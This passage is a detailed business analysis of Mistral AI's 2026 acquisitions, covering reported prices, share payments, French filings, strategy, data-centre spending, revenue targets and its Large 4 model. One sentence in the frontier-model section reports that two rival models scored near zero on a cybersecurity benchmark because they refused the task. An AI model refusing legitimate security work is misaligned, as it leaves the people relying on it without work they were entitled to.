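Mistral has not published an exact price for any of the five companies. It came closest with Pimento, which it told AFP cost "several million euros", as Dina reported. All the other figures come from the press, and some are much better supported than others.

### The reported prices

In May, French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* put Koyeb's "estimated" value at €24.3 million, without explaining who made the estimate or how. A notice on Chambers, a directory of law firms, names the venture firms Serena and Isai among the shareholders who agreed to sell Koyeb to Mistral, but does not give the price or form of payment.

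French Tech Journal, citing unnamed sources, put the Emmi AI deal at "close to €300M" in cash and shares, but gave the figure as more than €300 million in its headline. Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, reported a price of up to €330 million, based on documents.

On 21 September Paquette and Rees wrote that Mistral was offering about €3.8 million for Pimento, but they used a French verb form that marks information as unconfirmed. The next day Sifted, again citing documents, reported a price of €12.7 million in cash and shares. Mistral confirmed neither figure, and Dina pointed out that the lower one might not include the shares.

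| Company | Reported price | Basis | Confirmed by Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | €24.3 million | Unexplained estimate in French Tech Journal | No |
| Emmi AI | Close to €300 million, in cash and shares | Unnamed sources, French Tech Journal | No |
| Emmi AI | Up to €330 million | Documents, Sifted | No |
| Pimento | About €3.8 million | Paquette and Rees | Only "several million euros" |
| Pimento | €12.7 million, in cash and shares | Documents, Sifted | Only "several million euros" |
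| New Material | None | | |
| SkipLabs | None | | |

The two figures from documents are the most reliable, although a documented price may be a maximum or provisional one rather than the final price. The Koyeb figure is the least reliable of the five.

### How a company pays with new shares

A buyer that pays in shares creates new ones and gives them to the sellers in exchange for their company. This lets the buyer keep its cash, which mattered to Mistral in a year when it planned to spend about a billion on chips and data centres.

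For example, a company with 1,000,000 shares at €100 each is worth €100 million. If it buys a start-up for €5 million and pays with 50,000 new shares, the sellers own 50,000 of 1,050,000 shares, or 4.8% of the combined business. An investor who had 200,000 shares still has 200,000, but their stake falls from 20% to 19.0%, which is called dilution. In general, when a company with N shares issues m new ones, every existing stake shrinks to N / (N + m) of its former size.

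An investor's stake can shrink as a percentage without losing value. If the start-up is worth €5 million, the combined company is worth €105 million, and the investor's 19.0% is worth €20 million, as before. But if the start-up is worth only €2 million, the investor's stake falls to €19.4 million, because the existing owners have handed part of their wealth to the sellers. So they should care more about whether the company overpaid than about dilution itself.

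Mistral's purchases diluted its existing shareholders only slightly. Even if Mistral had paid the full €330 million for Emmi in shares at its September 2025 valuation of €11.7 billion, Emmi's sellers would have received about 2.7% of the combined company.

### What the sellers gain if Mistral grows

Sellers who take shares instead of a known amount of cash are investing in the buyer, and they gain or lose along with its other shareholders.

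Emmi's sellers probably did well from the Mistral shares they received. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) confirms that the €11.7 billion was a post-money valuation, and Orrick (2026), Mistral's law firm, put the post-money valuation after the September 2026 round at more than €21 billion. The later figure includes €3 billion that new investors had just paid in for new shares. The existing shares were therefore worth about €18 billion, so each had gained about 54%, less than the 80% rise in the total valuation. Shares worth €1 million at the 2025 price would have been worth about €1.54 million four months later, or slightly less after allowing for other shares that Mistral issued in between, including those for Emmi.

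That assumes Mistral priced the shares at the 2025 valuation, and it had good reason to set a higher price. On 12 June, less than four weeks after the Emmi announcement, Sifted's *Mistral in talks to raise at €20bn valuation, reports say* (2026) described the funding talks that led to the September round. If Mistral expected a valuation like that in May, the old price would have undervalued the shares.

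Another estimate of the gain comes from Nasdaq Private Market's *Mistral AI Stock*, which put a Mistral share at $34.58 on 5 May and $43.39 on 3 November. Sellers who received their shares at the May estimate would have been about 25% ahead by November. Nasdaq Private Market, a marketplace for shares in unlisted companies, bases its estimates on trading activity, public valuation data and its own information.

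These gains are on paper. Mistral has not gone public, and shareholders who want to sell through Nasdaq Private Market need the company's approval and a professional or wealthy buyer.

Serena may own some of these shares. It was a shareholder in Koyeb and led Emmi's seed round, so Mistral bought two of its portfolio companies in three months. It is not known whether Serena took cash or shares for either stake.

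### How French filings can reveal a private price

Mistral isn't listed on a stock exchange, so it doesn't have to announce what it pays for a company. But when it pays in shares, a French rule makes the payment hard to keep secret.

A seller who receives new Mistral shares pays for them with shares in a start-up, which French law calls a contribution in kind (*apport en nature*). Unlike cash, the start-up's shares have to be valued, and an inflated value would harm the existing shareholders, as in the example above. An independent contribution auditor (*commissaire aux apports*) therefore has to assess the value.

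Mistral AI's *Legal Notice* gives the company's legal form as a simplified joint-stock company, or SAS. *SAS*, a guide from the Greffe du Tribunal de commerce de Paris, the registry of the Paris commercial court, sets out the procedure for companies of this kind:

1. The company asks the commercial court to appoint one or more contribution auditors.
2. It files the auditors' report with the trade and companies register at least eight days before the shareholders vote on the deal.
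3. The shareholders hold an extraordinary general meeting and decide whether to issue the new shares.
4. The company publishes a notice in a journal of legal announcements and updates its entry in the register.

The register is public. An auditor's report normally describes what the sellers are contributing, how the company valued it and how many new shares they will get. A reporter who watches the filings can therefore work out the price, possibly before the deal closes.

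This is a plausible explanation for the Pimento leak. Sifted cited documents, and one published account gives the exact number of new shares. Paquette and Rees wrote that Mistral was about to complete the purchase, which is when the report would have been on file. But neither outlet is known to have named the register as its source, and Paquette and Rees also had a source close to the deal.

The same procedure would apply to Emmi even though it is Austrian, because the rule concerns the company that issues the shares. A purchase for cash alone doesn't need a contribution auditor. That could be why no prices have emerged for New Material and SkipLabs, but those deals are also recent and probably small, so reporters may not have looked for them.

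### The Pimento calculation

Kitson, crediting Konsulteer, gives the most detailed account of the Pimento deal. Mistral reportedly paid €3.6 million in cash for 48% of Pimento and issued 244,786 new shares for the remaining 52%, which implies a total price of €12.7 million.

Subtracting the cash leaves €9.1 million for the 244,786 shares, or €37.18 per share. Both totals are rounded, so the true figure could be between about €36.80 and €37.60.

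The payments work out very differently for the two parts of Pimento:

| | Part bought with cash | Part bought with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in Pimento | 48% | 52% |
| Payment | €3.6 million | 244,786 shares, worth about €9.1 million |
| Payment for each 1% of Pimento | €75,000 | €175,000 |
| Value of all of Pimento at that rate | €7.5 million | €17.5 million |

Each percentage point of Pimento that Mistral bought with shares cost it 2.3 times as much as one it bought with cash.

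The €37 a share implied by the Pimento deal almost exactly matches Nasdaq Private Market's November estimate of Mistral's share price, $43.39, or €37.30. The exchange rate comes from SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (2026), which converted €3 billion to about $3.49 billion, or about $1.16 to the euro.

The two figures may match because both come from the September funding round. Nasdaq Private Market uses public valuation data, and whoever calculated the €12.7 million probably multiplied the number of shares by the price in that round. Still, the match suggests that €37 was a realistic value for a Mistral share at the time, and €12.7 million a realistic total.

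Mistral's shares would have to be worth only about €16 each for both parts of Pimento to have cost the same per percentage point. Even at Nasdaq Private Market's estimate of $34.57 (almost €30) from late August, before the funding round, the part bought with shares would have cost nearly twice as much per point as the other part. The gap is therefore hard to explain unless the reported terms are wrong.

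### Why the two rates might differ

The deal may have treated all of Pimento's owners equally. If each sold 48% of their stake for cash and 52% for shares, they all received the same mix, worth an average of €127,000 for each 1% of the company. The two rates would then result only from how the contract divided the payment.

If different people received cash and shares, the most likely reason is that Mistral wanted to keep the staff. It bought Pimento mainly for its team, so it had an incentive to be generous to the founders and employees, and to pay them in shares that would tie them to Mistral. Such shares often come with conditions, such as losing some of them by leaving within a few years. Part of the €9.1 million would then be pay for future work. Outside investors, who wouldn't be working for Mistral, might have settled for cash. They had put €3 million into Pimento in 2023, so €3.6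 million would have given them a small profit. However, 48% would be an unusually large stake for a €3 million round, so some of the cash probably went to other owners.

Sellers might also have demanded more in shares because shares are risky and hard to sell. But they would have had to discount the shares by 57% to value €175,000 in shares the same as €75,000 in cash. That is a very steep discount for a company that had raised €3 billion two weeks earlier.

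If Mistral and Pimento fixed the number of shares before the September round, using the 2025 valuation, that could explain part of the gap. At €37 a share, the €21 billion valuation implies about 565 million shares, of which the September investors bought about 81 million. Dividing the 2025 valuation of €11.7 billion by the other 484 million gives roughly €24 a share. At that price, Mistral would have been offering €114,000 in shares for each 1% of Pimento, still about 50% more than the cash.

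Finally, the split itself could be wrong. Kitson's article reports the terms second-hand, misspells Koyeb, and places the September funding round a week before publication, when it was almost three weeks before. But its total agrees with Sifted's, and nobody is likely to invent a figure as specific as 244,786.

The cash payment may also explain the lower price that Paquette and Rees reported. Their figure of €3.8 million is close to the €3.6 million paid in cash, and could easily have come from a source who knew only about the cash or who included some costs. In that case, the two reports don't really conflict. Mistral's "several million euros" fits the cash better than the total, but is vague enough to cover both.

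The difference hardly matters to Mistral's other shareholders. The new shares are about 0.04% of the company, so an investor who held exactly 10% would hold 9.996% afterwards.

### What "up to" means for Emmi

Kitson gives Emmi's price as an estimated €330 million but omits the words "up to", which presents the maximum as the price. A deal might have a maximum for several reasons, and no public account of the Emmi deal establishes which one applies.

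The most familiar is an earn-out, part of the price that the buyer pays only if the acquired business meets agreed targets. Emmi's targets might have been for revenue, signing up industrial customers or releasing a model. An earn-out suits a young company like Emmi because a buyer and seller who disagree about its prospects can make part of the price depend on its results. A fixed price of €300 million plus €30 million for meeting targets would reconcile Sifted's figure with French Tech Journal's, but other splits are possible. Payments could also depend on the founders and researchers staying at Mistral for a set period.

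There may be no targets. Shareholders who authorise a company to issue new shares often set a maximum, and the company can issue fewer. If Sifted saw such an authorisation document, "up to" would refer to that maximum and not to any deal with the sellers.

Alternatively, the two outlets may have valued the same shares differently. Startupbusiness reported rumours that Mistral paid mostly in shares. If the price was €100 million in cash and €200 million in shares, assuming a 15% higher share price would raise the total from €300 million to €330 million.

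So the sellers could also end up with more than the ceiling. In the same example, if Mistral issued the shares at the 2025 valuation, they would have been worth about €308 million after the September round, for a total of €408 million. If an earn-out was part of the deal and Emmi misses its targets, the sellers could end up with less.

### Comparing the deals

The reported prices add up to €367 million if we take the higher figures for Emmi and Pimento. The table uses staff numbers of more than 30 for Emmi and 16 for Koyeb, including Koyeb's founders.

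| Company | Reported price | Staff joining | Price per employee | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | €24.3 million | 16 | €1.5 million | 7% |
| Emmi AI | Up to €330 million | More than 30 | Up to €11 million | 90% |
| Pimento | €12.7 million | Undisclosed | Unknown | 3% |

Emmi's share of the total is about the same whichever reports are right. With the lower figures, €300 million for Emmi and €3.8 million for Pimento, the total is €328 million and Emmi makes up 91% of it. This total leaves out New Material and SkipLabs, which would have to cost more than €45 million together to bring Emmi's share below 80%.

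SkipLabs alone could do that only at an extraordinary price. The six engineers that Le Monde Informatique counted would cost about €9 million at Koyeb's price per employee and €66 million at Emmi's. New Material's price and size are unknown, but a design studio would normally cost much less per person than a team of AI researchers.

Mistral probably paid about as much per employee for Pimento as for Koyeb. The per-employee prices would be equal if Pimento had eight employees, and it had five in 2023. Pimento was expensive relative to its 2025 operating income. The €12.7 million is 17 times that income, and even €3.8 million would be five times.

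Emmi cost about seven times as much per employee as Koyeb, only a year after Emmi's €15 million seed round, even though Koyeb came with a working cloud platform and paying customers. Price per employee is a crude measure, because it spreads the value of the whole company over its staff. Still, Mistral was evidently willing to pay far more for researchers who could build a new kind of model than for engineers who could run existing ones.

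## How the acquisitions fit Mistral's growth strategy

Mistral wants to sell large organisations everything they need to use AI: models, the computers that run them, and people who help put them to work. At the company's first conference, in late May 2026, Arthur Mensch argued that a supplier has to "own the full stack" to deploy AI in a business, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026). The stack is all the layers between the power supply and the finished application. Mistral already made models, so most of its acquisitions belong to the layers above and below them. Emmi AI is the main exception because it added a new kind of model.

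### What Mistral sells

Customers who use Mistral's models over the internet pay by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Those who run models on their own machines pay an annual licence fee, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. The free open-weight models help Mistral find these customers, because some developers who try them later pay for a more powerful model or a more reliable service.

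Mistral also sells software for adapting the models. SiliconANGLE describes Forge, a service for building custom models, and Studio, which turns those models into agents. Vibe is a ready-made agent that customers can run on their own premises, which makes it easier to comply with the rules in some industries.

The last part of the business is hands-on work. 中财网's *Mistral AI估值飙至231亿美元 收入暴增20倍* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, summarises a LinkedIn post in which Mensch wrote that Mistral earned most of its revenue by deploying models and agents for companies. It compares Mistral to Palantir, the American data company known for sending engineers to work with customers. The account is second-hand, but it fits what Mistral's customers describe. BNP Paribas, for example, used Mistral's models for the identity checks that banks must make on clients. A representative said at the May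 conference that the share of incomplete files had fallen from 80% to 10%.

All of this is easier to sell when customers are nervous about American suppliers, and they had a new reason to be in June 2026, when the United States limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models. Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* quotes Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, on the need to "maintain access" to AI, though he didn't name Anthropic. A bank that has downloaded a model to its own servers can keep using it even if the United States later restricts access.

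Mistral earned around 60% of its revenue in Europe in February, according to The Decoder, which cited the Financial Times. It works with governments, including those of France, Luxembourg, Greece, Morocco and Singapore. By September its customers included more than 125 large companies, and Bergqvist said growth was particularly strong in Asia and North America.

### Which income each acquisition supports

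The revenue figures Mistral has given are for the whole company, so they don't show what any of the five purchases has earned.

| Source of income | Acquisitions that support it | Revenue reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models and agents in Mistral's cloud | Koyeb, Pimento and probably SkipLabs | None separately |
| Models and agents on customers' own machines | Koyeb | None separately |
| Computing capacity | Koyeb | None separately, but Microsoft has made a multibillion-dollar commitment |
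| Custom models and deployment projects | New Material, and Emmi AI for industrial customers | None separately |

Koyeb appears in three rows because each of those businesses needs software that places and starts programs on servers. VentureBeat reported in May that Mistral had integrated Koyeb into Studio, for use both in Mistral's cloud and on customers' premises. That report is better evidence of integration than the similarity between the two products, though Mistral's product pages don't mention the integration.

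Emmi has the clearest path to new revenue. Mistral AI said it was buying Emmi to strengthen its position as an AI partner for industrial companies, and within days it launched a product for them, Mistral for Industrial Engineering. Mensch told the conference that AI already served office workers and programmers well but other engineers were "underserved".

Pimento and SkipLabs are more likely to affect revenue indirectly. If Vibe becomes easier to use or writes better code, customers may buy more subscriptions, but outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the increase came from 6 engineers or a small design team.

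New Material's contribution should be easier to see, because customers pay for projects. Mistral can also expand this work through the multiyear partnership it agreed in February with Accenture, a consulting firm with far more staff to send to customers. New Material could design a tool that Accenture's consultants install elsewhere, although neither company has announced this.

### The cost of the data centres

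FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) argues that Mistral has changed from a laboratory into an infrastructure company. A laboratory hires researchers and rents computing time, while an infrastructure company also has to find land, secure electricity, install thousands of GPUs and replace them before they are out of date.

Mistral started 2026 with a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. In February it announced a €1.2 billion investment in data centres in Sweden, its first outside France. In March it borrowed $830 million from seven banks to pay for construction, and in May it announced a smaller site for inference at Les Ulis, also near Paris.

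The September round was much larger, at €3 billion. Samsung Electronics led it, with the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and an existing investor, PSG Equity, as co-leads. Mistral AI called it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. The round valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, including the new money. FW.MEDIA pointed out that Mistral had not specified whether any existing shareholders sold shares in the round. If they did, some of the €3 billion went to them rather than to Mistral.

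The table compares these sums with the reported acquisition prices, which total €367 million using the higher figures for Emmi and Pimento. The rows overlap because the Swedish investment is part of the wider plan and the bank loan helps pay for it.

| Item | Amount | Acquisition total as a share of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish data centres, February | €1.2 billion | 31% | The Decoder |
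| Bank debt, March | $830 million (about €710 million) | 51% | VentureBeat |
| Plan for data centres in France and Sweden | €4 billion | 9% | VentureBeat |
| Equity round, September | €3 billion | 12% | Mistral AI |

The acquisitions competed with the data centres for money less than the percentages suggest. Emmi makes up about 90% of the total, and Mistral reportedly paid for it largely in shares. The other reported prices add up to €37 million, or about 1% of the September round. Mistral also bought Koyeb and Emmi before that round, so for its biggest purchase it needed a high valuation from investors more than their cash.

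Even €3 billion is small compared with what Mistral plans to build. It aims to have 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and 1,000 megawatts by 2030. Bruyères-le-Châtel has 40 megawatts, Les Ulis was to have 10, and the Swedish site is planned at 23. These add up to 73 megawatts, so Mistral needs other sites or big extensions to reach even the 2027 target.

Mistral's existing plans suggest that a gigawatt of capacity would cost roughly between €20 billion and €52 billion. If the €1.2 billion for Sweden pays for just the 23-megawatt site, each megawatt costs about €52 million. If the €4 billion plan covers the first 200 megawatts, each costs €20 million. The lower figure may leave out some of the chips. By September, Mistral had raised roughly €6 billion in total, including debt.

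### Getting customers to pay for the capacity

Mistral can't build on that scale with its own money, so it is asking customers to commit to capacity in advance. In August it introduced European Compute Units, through which companies commit to buying computing power for several years. Mistral uses their combined commitments to help decide what to build and where. Customers can use their units on any product in Mistral Compute. The heads of ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM and the travel technology company Amadeus praised Mistral's plans in the announcement, but Mistral did not disclose how much any of them had committed.

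Microsoft made the largest known commitment on 21 July, when it agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. Dastin, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, reported that the agreement gave Microsoft no new stake in Mistral and that Mensch declined to provide details. In the companies' joint release, carried by the news agency AAP, Microsoft committed to using "part of this capacity". Microsoft is therefore a customer for the data centres, and its spending depends on Mistral having capacity to deliver.

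Mistral is not unusual in this. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026) noted that several large AI developers had begun selling computing power because high-end chips were scarce.

The agreement also helps Mistral sell models. Microsoft added Medium 3.5 to two of its tools for building AI applications, and companies that run Microsoft's cloud software in their own data centres will be able to use Mistral's open models there.

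The arrangement with Microsoft complicates the argument about European independence. Azure customers will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres, but they will still depend on Microsoft for the rest of the service. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called it a combination of American and European technology. NVIDIA designs the chips in the United States, and in February some of Mistral's own products still ran on large American cloud companies' servers. However, Mistral offers a version of its newest model that it runs entirely by itself in Europe, under European law. Its customers can therefore choose different degrees of independence, and probably pay for them.

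Mistral's decision to host other developers' models, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, follows the same commercial logic. A customer who prefers that model can run it on the same servers, with the same guarantees, and Mistral still earns money from the computing. Mistral argued that companies increasingly combine several models and shouldn't have to move their data each time they add one. Hosting outside models makes the capacity business less dependent on Mistral having the best model. It also makes Koyeb's skills more useful, because a cloud with many different models and customers has more work to schedule.

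Demand outside Europe is harder to measure. On 24 August Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, worth "hundreds of millions of Euros". The announcement doesn't specify who will pay whom, or over how many years. Mistral would explore using HUMAIN's data centres, so some of the money could go to HUMAIN.

### How close Mistral is to a billion

Mistral's revenue target has appeared in at least three versions. It was €1 billion in revenue in a story from Davos, which the blog climateerinvest (2026) reposted, and $1 billion of ARR in February reporting. In April, Mistral expected its monthly revenue to reach $80 million by year-end, according to a later SiliconANGLE article.

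They require quite different sales. The table converts euros at the September rate of about $1.16.

| Target or forecast | What it requires | Source |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion in revenue during 2026 | An average of $97 million a month, all year | climateerinvest, VentureBeat |
| $1 billion of ARR by year-end | $83 million in December | The Decoder, Landauro and Howcroft |
| $80 million a month by year-end | $80 million in December, an annual rate of $960 million | SiliconANGLE |

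The run rate of just over $400 million that PYMNTS reported in February means that Mistral's sales in January were about $33 million. Suppose that sales then grew by the same percentage every month and reached the forecast $80 million in December. They would have to grow by 8.4% a month:

| Quarter | Sales |
|---|---|
| January to March | $108 million |
| April to June | $137 million |
| July to September | $174 million |
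| October to December | $222 million |
| Whole year | $641 million |

With revenue of $80 million in December, Mistral would finish the year at an annual rate of $960 million, nearly $1 billion, but would have booked only about €550 million. If December is its best month, as one would expect in a growing company, booked revenue for the year cannot reach €1 billion.

VentureBeat gave the target as €1 billion in revenue for 2026, but the same article quoted Mensch as saying Mistral was "on track to surpass $1 billion in annual recurring revenue". The most likely explanation is that Mistral had only one target, a revenue rate to reach by December, and some reports described it loosely.

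The latest news on it is Bergqvist's statement to Reuters on 8 September that Mistral was on track. He didn't give the current figure, and the last published run rate appears to be February's, so outsiders can't check his claim.

It is also unclear whether the target includes Microsoft's payments. If Microsoft had agreed to pay, say, $2 billion in equal amounts over five years, that would be $400 million a year, or 40% of the target. If the target included those payments, Mistral could reach it with much slower growth in sales of models and services, the businesses that Emmi, Pimento and New Material are supposed to help.

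### Mistral and its larger rivals

Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion.

Landauro and Howcroft put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, about 40 times Mistral's $24 billion. The gap in revenue is even wider. Investors valued Anthropic at about 14 times its annualized revenue of $68 billion (four times its quarterly revenue), and Mistral at 24 times the annual sales rate it hopes to have in December. The investors in Mistral's September round must expect many more years of fast growth, and the acquisitions are part of what they are paying for.

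OpenAI and Anthropic are also investing in the kind of work New Material does. FrenchWeb noted that both were moving towards helping companies turn models into everyday tools. The American companies can often reach customers through software those customers already use. On the day Mistral introduced its latest large model, OpenAI announced a wider partnership with Atlassian, which makes popular project management software, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026). A small design studio helps Mistral compete for customers who want custom products, but it can't match that reach.

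### One offer, or five unrelated purchases?

FrenchWeb interpreted the first four acquisitions as additions to a single offer of a model, the means to run it and help building an application. SkipLabs also fits, since companies that let agents write their software will want the code checked.

Mistral has combined some of the acquired technology with its own. Koyeb's technology is in Studio, and Emmi's models are in a product alongside Mistral's language models. Forge gives customers the same software that Mistral used to train its newest model. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that this software can run tens of thousands of training attempts in parallel and includes sandboxes and tests that check the results. The Koyeb and SkipLabs teams could therefore improve the training system as well as the products.

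ASML comes closest to being a customer for Mistral's whole offer. It was an early partner for Forge and for the industrial product, and its chief executive publicly supports Mistral's plans for computing capacity. But ASML is also Mistral's largest shareholder and has its own reasons to try everything Mistral offers. A more convincing example would be a company with no stake in Mistral that chose it because it provides all of these products together.

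A less flattering interpretation is that Mistral made a series of small hires with little in common. The acquired staff came from cloud computing, fluid dynamics, advertising, design and programming languages. Koyeb, Emmi and SkipLabs together brought about 52 people to a company that had 1,000 employees in May. Pimento, bought mainly for its developers, is the hardest to explain as part of a plan.

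This interpretation is mostly right for Pimento and SkipLabs, which brought useful people whose previous products have no obvious future at Mistral. It doesn't work for Emmi. Mistral made a strategic decision when it spent around €300 million on that one start-up, opened an office in its home city and launched a product line around its technology. Koyeb also filled a gap that Mistral would otherwise have had to fill itself when it was promising customers a managed cloud.

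VentureBeat raised a related concern that so many activities could stretch Mistral too thin. Mistral now builds data centres, trains models, simulates car crashes, sells an office assistant and sends teams to customers. It faces well-funded competitors in nearly all of these businesses. FrenchWeb wrote that the next challenge was to make the parts work together without taking on the constraints of all of them.

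Mistral has simplified one area, its model lineup. Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, told the May conference that the company had merged its separate models for images, reasoning and programming into Medium 3.5. Researchers have fewer models to maintain as a result, but the change doesn't reduce the number of businesses Mensch has to run.

### Is Mistral giving up on frontier models?

Mistral became known for open models that could compete with the best in the world. Critics say it has since become less ambitious. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI*, an article on the French programming site Developpez.com, says Mistral began as a direct rival to OpenAI, lost ground because it lacked computing power and funding, and now makes its money from digital sovereignty. The acquisitions can seem to fit this account, because none of the five companies made large language models.

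Mistral says research comes first. When it announced its September funding round, it called frontier research "the foundation underpinning its infrastructure, products and sovereignty". Mensch told CNBC that the aim was to train "bigger and faster models" (Kobie, 2026, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*).

Four weeks later, on 6 October, Mistral gave the claim some support by opening a preview of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 NVIDIA GPUs in its own European data centres. Lample had promised the model for the summer, so it was a little late, but Mistral released the weights later that month as planned. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported that organisations could run the model on their own computers.

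Deutscher wrote that Mistral's Large 4 was well behind frontier models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the most popular coding benchmarks, but ahead of several leading open models, including Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a blind comparison that Mistral organised, professional annotators rated the coding quality of five models from 1 to 5. Large 4 averaged 3.74, behind Claude Opus 5 at 4.22 and slightly ahead of three Chinese models. This result calls for some caution because Mistral was testing its own model, but it is consistent with Deutscher's assessment.

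Large 4 did better in cybersecurity. It scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that involves reproducing a real flaw in open-source software and then repairing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task, so the result shows that Large 4 is useful for this work but is little evidence of whether it is more capable than they are. The distinction between usefulness and capability may not matter to a security team that needs the work done.

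Mistral has kept its promise to be open, but its models are at the frontier only among open models and in a few specialised fields. The acquisitions did not cause this shortfall. Even Emmi, by far the most expensive, cost about a tenth of what Mistral raised in September, and much of the price was reportedly paid in shares, which could not have bought GPUs directly.

Large 4's size is also a reason Mistral might want a cloud business, even if it cared only about open models. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about a terabyte, which would fill the memory of 13 NVIDIA H100s before counting the extra memory the model needs to run. A large bank can afford this hardware, but many smaller organisations that can download the model will have to rent hardware to run it.

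In October Mensch said that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within a few months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). To do that, it will need much more computing power for training. The Decoder reported in February that Mistral uses its chips for customers during the day and for training at night, which gets more use out of each one. But Mistral has promised part of its European capacity to Microsoft, and selling more may leave less for its own models until the new data centres open.
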